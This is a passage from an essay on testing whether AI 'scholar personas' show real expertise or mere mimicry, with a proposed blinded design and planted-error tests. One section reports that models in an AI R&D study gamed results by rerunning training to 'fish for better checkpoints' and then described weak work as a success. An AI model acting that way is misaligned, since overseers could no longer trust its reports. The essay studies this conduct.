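The models also had little to work with, since the search supplied only two past papers at a time. The standard prompt presented them as inspiration for solving the new problem and included no instruction to think like their author, so a model that borrowed a method from them was roughly following the prompt.

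When the researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a written profile of a scholar's habits of thought and had it rewrite its proposals to fit, the average mark for those habits rose from 3.52 to 3.97. This is the study's most favourable result for files like Deng and Liu's. But the profile had the same five headings as the marking scheme, and the researchers told the model to replace generic terms with the scholar's favourite keywords, so the higher marks may show only that the model could follow the marking scheme. Training a separate copy of the model on each scholar's papers left the average almost unchanged, at 3.55.

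### Do paper introductions reveal how someone thinks?

Gu and colleagues extracted each researcher's reasoning from the introductions of their papers. They argue that an introduction sets out a problem, a motive, an approach and a solution, similar to the stages of problem-solving that psychologists describe. They used only first-author papers so that the reasoning would belong mainly to one person. They concede that discussion, revision and the conventions of a field also shape the published text.

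Researchers usually write or rewrite a paper's introduction when they know how the work turned out. They leave out the ideas that failed and give the motive that best justifies the result. In AI research, the first author is often a student whose supervisor helped choose the problem, so a senior researcher's first-author papers may record someone else's judgement.

Introductions still give some evidence of how a scholar thinks. Someone who repeatedly approaches problems by questioning the data probably does think that way, and a scholar's published objections to other people's methods are a fair guide to what the scholar would object to next. But much of a historian's judgement lies in decisions that never reach print, such as which account books to distrust and when to stop looking. Kassis makes the same point about his own files, and suggests interviewing experts about particular cases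 or observing them at work. Neither study tested such material, so their results don't show whether models are unable to take on a scholar's judgement or haven't had access to it.

### Does an expert role make a model more accurate?

A scholar persona is also an instruction to behave like an expert, which might improve the model's work no matter which expert is named. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested 100 detailed profiles of professions, which K-Dense also publishes. A typical profile has about 2,500 words on methods, tools and common mistakes. For each of 4,488 science questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash received a matching profile, only that profile's opening sentence, a general guide to scientific rigour, an unrelated profession's profile, or the line "You are a helpful assistant."

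The matching profile scored 0.6 percentage points lower than the helpful-assistant line, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points lower to 0.2 higher. It also scored 0.3 points lower than the unrelated profile, so matching the profile to the question's subject made little difference.

On 60 longer bioinformatics problems, the profile reduced the share the model solved from 56.7% to 46.7%, mostly because the model reread the long profile at every step and more often reached its limit on text or time. In the one run for which Kassis reports the breakdown, the model solved about 88% of the problems it finished, with or without the profile.

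Tests on older models gave more mixed results. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine models expert roles in 27 tasks with checkable answers. Depending on the model and the role, accuracy improved or did not change significantly in 78% to 100% of the tasks. One large model improved significantly in 37% of tasks when its role closely fitted each question. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. The result of a single comparison between a model with a persona and one without could therefore depend on incidental wording.

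In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that a brief expert role lowered a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. The same kind of role raised the scores AI judges gave for writing and for extracting information from a text. The researchers say their science persona added no knowledge but led the model to structure its answers in a way the judge rated more highly.

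Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how expert an answer seemed separately from how accurate it was. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, they asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions and had another model mark the answers out of 5. When a search chose a suitable expert role, the mark for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. If senior academics respond in the same way, a persona could raise their opinion of a report without making it more accurate.

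An AI judge gave the marks. Xiao and colleagues also found that roles helped somewhat with questions asking for medical or psychological advice, where a cautious professional manner is part of a good answer. Refereeing is also a form of advice, so a role may help there too. None of these experiments supplied a named scholar's writings, so they measure only the effect of the role.

### Why digital twins stay close to the base model

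In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses information about a particular person to predict that person's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of ordinary Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions about personality, preferences, reasoning and background. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article, and compared each twin's answers with the real person's.

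The average correlation was 0.20. A correlation of that size means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. The researchers also measured how close each answer came:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers / range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
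|---|---|---|
| All survey answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 75% is only two percentage points above the 73% that the base model reached with no information about the person. The twins' answers were also closer on average to the base model's (a distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but the researchers also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation with any set-up was 0.23.

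The correlation somewhat understates the twins' accuracy, because people don't always answer the same question the same way and no twin could predict that noise. Survey answers are also very different from a scholar's books. Someone who has defended a position for thirty years has left much better evidence of it than a list of personality ratings. The figure of 0.20 therefore shouldn't be applied directly to Hallam. The comparison with an uninformed base model can still be applied, since the twins would have looked fairly accurate without it.

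Peng and colleagues also explain how twins can differ from one another in the right direction without being accurate. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. If their twins answer 3 and 5, they preserve the difference between the two people, but each twin is still off by one point, as it would be if both had answered 3. Similarly, assessors saw a contrast between Deng and Liu's two bots, but both bots could still decide particular cases quite differently from the people they imitate.

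Some of the twins' errors in imitating people made them more capable than those people. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly where people got them wrong, and to make more rational choices. A scholar persona could likewise point out a statistical mistake that the scholar would have missed.

### Who should get the credit for Hallam's report?

On this evidence, the base model should get the credit for anything in the report that a well-read historian would have noticed, such as the harvest counted twice. That could change if a test showed that the base model misses such errors.

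A scholar's writings can give a model facts it could not have supplied from memory. Suppose one of Hallam's early articles lists the towns where magistrates fixed the price of grain, and the persona uses it to show that the manuscript's prices are official. The report is then better because of Hallam's research, but searching her articles without imitating her might have helped just as much.

Neither study has shown that a model acquires a scholar's judgement. That isn't strong evidence that it can't, since Kassis's tests were too easy and Gu and colleagues gave their models two papers at a time. The boundary between access and judgement is also less clear than the experiments suggest. If Hallam's file contains the rule that official prices can't reveal a shortage, and the persona correctly applies it to a town she never studied, then some of her judgement has reached the new case through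 the text. It is harder to know what the persona would do when two of her rules conflict or the evidence is of a kind she never wrote about, which is when an editor would most want Hallam herself.

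## What design would separate competence from mimicry?

A test of the Hallam persona has to show whether its reports are good and whether Hallam's writings made them good. Stanford researchers developed a sound way to judge quality in the 1970s, when they tested MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics.

### How specialists judged MYCIN

MYCIN resembled a scholar persona in that its rules came largely from the experience of human specialists. An early evaluation was hard to interpret because the judges were not blind and disagreed about the best treatments. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better evaluation.

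A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose a treatment from the same written summary of each case. The treatment given by the patient's own doctors made a tenth prescription for each case.

Eight specialists from other institutions then received all ten prescriptions for each case, in random order and in a standard format. They did not know who the prescribers were, or that one was a computer. Each specialist first wrote their own recommendation, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

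| Prescriber | Ratings that accepted the treatment | Cases a majority accepted (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5% | 3–5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The faculty specialists averaged only 55.5% approval. Without that comparison, a rate of 65% would look mediocre. The student's 30% shows that the judges could tell weak work from strong. Deng and Liu's study had no equivalent of either the specialists or the student.

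MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only 52 ratings to 50, so the study doesn't show that it was better than the best specialists. The statistical test accounted for differences between judges but not between cases, and the ranking might have been different with another ten patients.

The last column doesn't depend on opinion, since doctors eventually identified the cause of each infection. It doesn't always match the ratings. The faculty member the judges rated lowest never missed a treatable cause, while the one they rated highest missed one. But the patients' own doctors also missed none, partly because they tended to prescribe several drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three, one drug or none would have been enough. Similarly, a referee who objected to everything in a manuscript would catch every error.

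Yu and colleagues had an easier job than researchers testing a persona, because a prescription is a few drug names and doses, and a standard format removes nearly all its style. A referee report has hundreds of words of prose, so researchers have to vary that prose deliberately to find out how much it affects the experts' judgments.

### Crossing content with wording

Suppose the organisers collect reports on the same manuscripts from six sources:

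- Hallam herself;
- Senior Lecturers;
- Lecturers;
- the Hallam persona;
- a persona of the wrong scholar, built in the same way from the books of Pell, an invented historian of poor relief;
- the base model, with a general guide to refereeing about as long as Hallam's file.

The guide matters because instructions alone can greatly improve a model's work. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to review them. It found 12% of the errors with a one-sentence request and 37% with long reviewing instructions. If the plain model gets one sentence and the persona gets a ten-page file, the persona may do better because its file includes instructions to work carefully.

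Pell's persona tests whether any historian's file would work as well as Hallam's. It can't replace the base model as a comparison, because the wrong file may hurt performance, as a stranger's papers did in experiments by Gu and colleagues.

An editor who doesn't know where each report came from then reduces it to a list of criticisms, noting the evidence for each one, how serious it is and what the author should do about it. A writer turns each list into two reports, one in neutral prose and one in Hallam's voice. Hallam's own reports go through the same process, so that judges never compare an original with a rewritten text. No judge marks both versions of the same report.

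Researchers have done something similar with fiction. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used 30 of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tell one short story in many different ways. GPT-4 wrote its own version in each style, so all the texts told the same story. Labels naming the author changed AI evaluators' choices about two and a half times as much as they changed people's, which is a good reason not to replace the panel with a model.

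The judges of quality are historians who know the evidence but not Hallam's work. Invented averages for their marks out of 100 might look like this:

| Source of the content | Neutral wording | Hallam's voice | Gain from the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallam | 76 | 78 | 2 |
| Senior Lecturers | 68 | 72 | 4 |
| Lecturers | 62 | 68 | 6 |
| Hallam persona | 67 | 72 | 5 |
| Pell persona | 65 | 69 | 4 |
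| Base model | 66 | 69 | 3 |

The style effect is the average gain from the voice, or 24 / 6 = 4 marks.

The competence effect is the difference in marks between the persona and people of known rank, using neutral wording only. The persona scores 67, which is 5 marks above the Lecturers (62) and 1 mark below the Senior Lecturers (68).

The scholar-specific effect is the persona's neutral mark minus the base model's, or 67 − 66 = 1. It has two parts. Giving the model any historian's file lowered its mark by one (65 − 66 = −1), and using Hallam's file instead of Pell's raised it by two (67 − 65 = 2).

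A panel that compared the persona's report in Hallam's voice with plainly written reports by Lecturers would have seen the persona lead by ten marks, 72 to 62. Four of those ten marks come from the base model, one from Hallam's material and five from her voice.

The last column of the table shows that Hallam's voice adds six marks to the Lecturers' reports and only two to her own, which shrinks the gap between them from 14 marks to 10. If real marks looked like this, the voice would be partly hiding weak content, as engaging delivery did in the lecture experiment.

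Some of these effects are much easier to measure than others. Suppose each cell of the table averages 60 independent marks with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the style effect, which draws on all 720 marks, is about 0.7. For the one-mark difference between the persona and the base model it is 10 × √(2/60), or 1.8, so the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d between two cells, the organisers need this many marks in each:

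n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / d²

n is about 63 for a difference of five marks and about 1,570 for a difference of one. The formula gives too small an n if the marks come from only a few manuscripts, since a manuscript on grain prices may suit the Hallam persona unusually well, and extra judges can't make up for having too few manuscripts.

### Can anyone change the wording without changing the thought?

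Rephrasing a report may improve or damage it. Suppose Hallam writes in one report that dearth is often worst where the prices are quietest. A neutral version might read "official prices can conceal a shortage", which is clearer but turns a hint into a definite criticism. The writer may also drop a "perhaps" that expressed real doubt.

The organisers can measure this damage by asking people who haven't seen the original list to reconstruct it from each finished report, then comparing the lists. If readers recover 95% of the points from the neutral versions but only 80% from the versions in Hallam's voice, the two sets differ in content as well as wording, and the estimate of the style effect is unreliable. The organisers should also have judges mark some reports in their original wording, because rewriting a Lecturer's muddled report may raise its score a lot, and an editor who has to use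 such reports will care how clear they are.

A deeper objection in the humanities is that the wording may be part of the thought, as when Hallam distinguishes scarcity from dearth. A neutral version that deleted this distinction would be a worse report, and the organisers would wrongly think it had lost only style.

They can handle this case by keeping the distinction and changing the words. "Too little grain" and "grain too dear for the poor to buy" make the same distinction without sounding like her. A workable rule is to treat a feature as content if removing it would change what counts as evidence or what the author has to do. By this rule, the order of an argument is often content, and Deng and Liu thought this ordering explained most of their bots' likeness to the scholars. People who know the field should apply the rule before anyone marks the reports, and the organisers should publish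 the cases on which those people disagreed.

Hallam's own reports are a check on how well the neutral rewriting has worked. If her reports lose 15 marks when reworded and everyone else's lose four, the rewriting has probably destroyed something she was doing with language. In the invented table, her reports lose only two marks, so this is not a concern.

A philosophical essay may persuade through an image that nobody can paraphrase without loss, and an aphorism can't be split into content and wording at all. A method that relies on separating the two can't be used to judge such texts. This limitation matters less for referee reports and comments on theses, where the scholar has to tell an author what is wrong.

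### Cases where Hallam and the base model disagree

The organisers need a separate test to find out whether the persona decides as Hallam would, because marks for quality cannot show this. The test needs new cases in which her decision differs from the base model's. To find them, Hallam reads short descriptions of manuscripts and privately records whether she would reject each one and why. The base model does the same, and the organisers keep the cases where the two decisions differ. If Hallam and the model agree three times out of four, she has to decide 120 cases to yield 30 for the test.

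By construction the base model scored zero on those 30 cases when the organisers chose them. Comparing the persona with that zero would be unfair, because models vary from one run to the next and a second run of the base model would match Hallam's decision on some of them. Hallam is not perfectly consistent either. The organisers should therefore run the base model afresh and ask Hallam to decide the same cases again some months later. Suppose that the fresh base model matches her original decision in 6 of the 30 cases, Pell's persona in 7, Hallam's persona in 15 and Hallam herself in 24. Then:

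transfer = (persona − base model) / (Hallam again − base model) = (15 − 6) / (24 − 6) = 0.5

The persona closes half the gap between the base model and Hallam. Pell's persona scores (7 − 6) / 18, or about 0.06, so the result does not come from using just any historian's file. Kassis would also compare which cues the expert and the model detect and when each stops looking. This helps rule out a persona that rejects the right manuscripts for the wrong reasons.

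Good agreement with Hallam says nothing about whether she was right. For that the organisers need tasks with answers that don't depend on her.

### Planted errors

A referee either finds the errors planted in a manuscript or doesn't, whatever the prose is like, but people shouldn't be expected to find them all. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, received three papers with nine major errors in each. On average they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine. Short training courses hardly helped. A persona that found four would have beaten the average reviewer while missing more than half of the major errors.

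Missing an error can also change a referee's advice. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

Models sometimes do much better than this. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 systems caught 71 and the worst caught 30. GPT-5.4, the base model for Deng and Liu's bots, had no scholar's file and caught 60 without extended reasoning and 56 with it. This result makes it more likely that plain GPT-5.4 could have written acceptable referee reports on heritage studies. It doesn't show that GPT-5.4 referees better than the *BMJ*'s reviewers, who were looking for different errors in different papers. To compare models with people, organisers have to give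 both the same manuscripts.

The difficulty of the errors largely determines the scores. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found almost everything, as they did in Kassis's engineering tasks. In *ProReviewer* (2026), each of 115 papers contained a single reasoning error, and the best detection rate was 27%. Some systems recorded an error in their working notes but left it out of the review, so organisers should score only the report that an editor would receive. A pilot with a few human referees and the base model would show whether scores are far enough from both zero and perfect for a persona to raise or lower them.

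Organisers must also ensure that a careful reader could find each error. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, left evidence against every planted error elsewhere in the manuscript. Two older models found 12.1% of the 145 errors, or 22.2% when their instructions included a sentence telling them to verify claims. Without figures, they gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 both to papers that human reviewers had liked and to papers they had not. Half of the models' reviews of text-only manuscripts described figures they had never received. The models had learned that reviews discuss figures, and were imitating the genre rather than a particular scholar.

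A referee can find more errors by making more comments. In Litvak's study, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 and caught 52. An editor would read about 11 comments for every planted error that GPT-5.5 caught and about four for every one that Claude caught. Some of the other comments may have been correct, because the papers had faults besides the planted ones, but Litvak did not check.

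Zubeldia and colleagues dealt with this by also giving the systems clean copies of their 30 papers. Most systems raised clearly false objections less than 10% of the time, but their criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. When the researchers checked these criticisms with software that uses computer algebra, 30% were false for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine-learning papers.

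Clean copies are especially useful for testing Hallam's favourite question, which is who kept the book. In Litvak's study, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where he had deleted something a reader needed. An organiser could likewise delete the sentence saying that the town clerk recorded the magistrates' prices. A good referee would then ask who kept the book, but so would a persona that asks this of every manuscript, and it would get credit for a habit. If the persona also asks this of the clean copy, which answers the question, that counts as a false alarm. The organisers should give full credit only if the report also explains why the answer matters.

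The manuscripts should be unpublished, or the models should have no internet access. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) warns that a system could otherwise find the original paper and compare it with the altered one.

### Problems without a published answer

Finding planted errors is a small part of scholarship, and the test covers only faults the organisers thought of. Answering a real research question before anyone has published the answer is harder.

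In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

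The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they abandoned ambitious ideas after weak tests. One tried a few measures, found no useful signal and concluded that none existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". That objection is about reasoning, so rewriting the prose would not remove it. Other objections were to prose that was "dense and heavily hedged", so style may have counted against the agents. Having reviewers judge both papers in a neutral style would have shown how much.

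The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to each question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A doctoral student's attempt at the same question, in the same format, would have made blinding possible and shown how well an inexperienced human does in six days.

Measuring the result instead of reading the paper is safer still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both wrote up their work as a success, and a panel that read only the write-ups might have been impressed. But both had repeated nearly identical training runs until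 chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing that method without attribution. Testing each new base model therefore requires problems more recent than its training data. The scores will date quickly, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve.

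Historians can build this kind of test from an archive. Suppose Hallam has found a letter in which a town's magistrates fix the price of grain, and has told nobody. The organisers give the persona, the base model and several historians the town's price records without the letter, and ask whether the prices are official and how sure they are. The letter provides the correct answer, as the identified infection did for Yu and colleagues. One letter covers only one case, so the organisers would want a dozen such documents from different archives.

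### Follow-up questions

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly responded to reviewers' criticism of their drafts by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and seldom reconsidered the approach. A panel that saw only the final report would know little about how its author responds to an objection, whereas Turing's examiner learned this by following up each answer.

An examination of the persona could start with the same few questions for every candidate, including the human comparators. The examiner reads each answer and writes a follow-up aimed at its weakest point. The examiner might change a fact, asking whether the candidate would still reject the manuscript if the clerk had recorded what buyers really paid, or ask what evidence would change the candidate's mind. An editor puts all the answers into neutral wording and releases them after the same delay, so that neither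 phrasing nor speed reveals the machine. Other specialists mark the transcripts, because an examiner who has spent an hour with a pleasant candidate may mark generously.

The examiner should also make some bad objections, as confidently as the good ones. A persona that agrees with every objection will look open-minded if all the objections are good. Suppose a persona corrects 8 of 10 wrong answers after a sound objection and abandons 6 of 10 right answers after an unsound one. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives it a score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Senior Lecturers who correct 7 of 10 wrong answers and abandon 1 of 10 right ones score 0.6, even though they correct fewer wrong answers.

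The results depend on the examiner's skill, and no two candidates face quite the same questions. Having several examiners each question every candidate would reduce this problem. Written questions with no follow-ups, like those in Collins's test, are easier to standardise, so it makes sense to use both methods.

### When a proof is enough

Mathematicians don't need most of this. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to an account quoted in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told Anthropic's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model.

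The validity of such a proof does not depend on whose style it is in or what rank of mathematician might have written it. Anyone with enough training can check each step, so a panel's average mark would add nothing to that check.

A checked proof is weaker evidence of who or what deserves the credit. According to the same source, expertise can enter unnoticed through the choice of problem, a model's training and the verification of its answers. Mathematicians also still have to judge which results are worth having. But nobody needs to separate competence from mimicry when the result is a proof. History has few tests this clear, and the letter in the archive is about the closest equivalent.

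### How to read the results

Before collecting any marks, the organisers should write down their predictions and the smallest differences that would matter for an equivalence test. The table shows how they might interpret the main patterns.

| Pattern of results | Reading |
|---|---|
| In neutral wording, the persona and the base model both match Senior Lecturers, and they find similar numbers of planted errors | Competence of the base model |
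| The Hallam and Pell personas beat the base model by about the same amount | Competence of the base model, which worked better with a historian's instructions |
| The persona gets high marks in Hallam's voice, but its neutral reports score below the Lecturers' and miss most planted errors | Mimicry |
| Experts recognise Hallam's voice, but the persona's decisions are no closer to hers than the base model's are | Mimicry of Hallam; any good work belongs to the base model |
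| Where Hallam and the base model differ, the persona sides with her much more often than a fresh base model or the Pell persona does, and for her reasons | Judgement transfer |
| The persona sides with Hallam, including where independent evidence shows that she is wrong | Judgement transfer without a gain in competence |
| The persona beats the base model, but a base model that can search Hallam's articles does equally well | No verdict on judgement, because her facts could explain the gain |
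| Judges give Lecturers and Senior Lecturers the same marks, or nearly everyone scores close to the maximum | No verdict |
| The confidence interval includes both no difference and a difference that would matter | No verdict |

More than one reading of the invented scores can be right. The base model accounted for most of the work's quality, and Hallam's voice added five marks. The persona also scored 0.5 for transfer in cases where Hallam and the base model disagreed. Both findings can be true if such cases are rare among ordinary manuscripts, or if Hallam is right in only about half of them.

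A base model with a search tool is an extra source, and organisers who can't include one should not claim from better marks alone that judgement has transferred. They could still claim this from the disputed cases, provided Hallam has never published her view of them.

### A version for one department

A history department could run a smaller test on one of its members, with her consent. It needs six unpublished manuscripts, such as colleagues' draft chapters, with three errors planted in each. The persona, the base model with a refereeing guide, a Senior Lecturer and a Lecturer each write a report of at most 300 words on every manuscript. An editor then prepares two versions of each report, one neutral and one in the scholar's voice, which makes 48 texts.

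Six historians from other universities act as judges. Each reads all six manuscripts and four reports on each manuscript, one from every source. The wording of the reports varies between judges, so that three judges mark each version. Each judge therefore reads 24 short reports, far fewer than the 100 prescriptions that each specialist assessed for Yu and colleagues. After marking, the judges guess who wrote each report, to test the blinding. The manuscripts' authors decide whether any criticism beyond the planted errors is false.

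The test would produce 144 marks. If they have a standard deviation of 10 and are roughly independent, the department would have an 80% chance of detecting a style effect of about 4.7 marks, or a difference of about 6.6 marks between two sources. It could therefore discover that the persona is much worse than the Lecturer, or that a good part of the persona's appeal comes from the voice. One Senior Lecturer and one Lecturer are too few to represent their ranks, so the department shouldn't claim that the persona has reached either rank.

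A test with six manuscripts would almost certainly not detect a one-mark gain from the scholar's writings. If the department mainly wants to know whether the persona has her judgement, her time would be better spent on the disputed cases. These need no panel, and including the Pell persona would take almost no extra work. Eighty short cases, with disagreement on a quarter of them, would give 20 decisions on which to compare the persona with the scholar.
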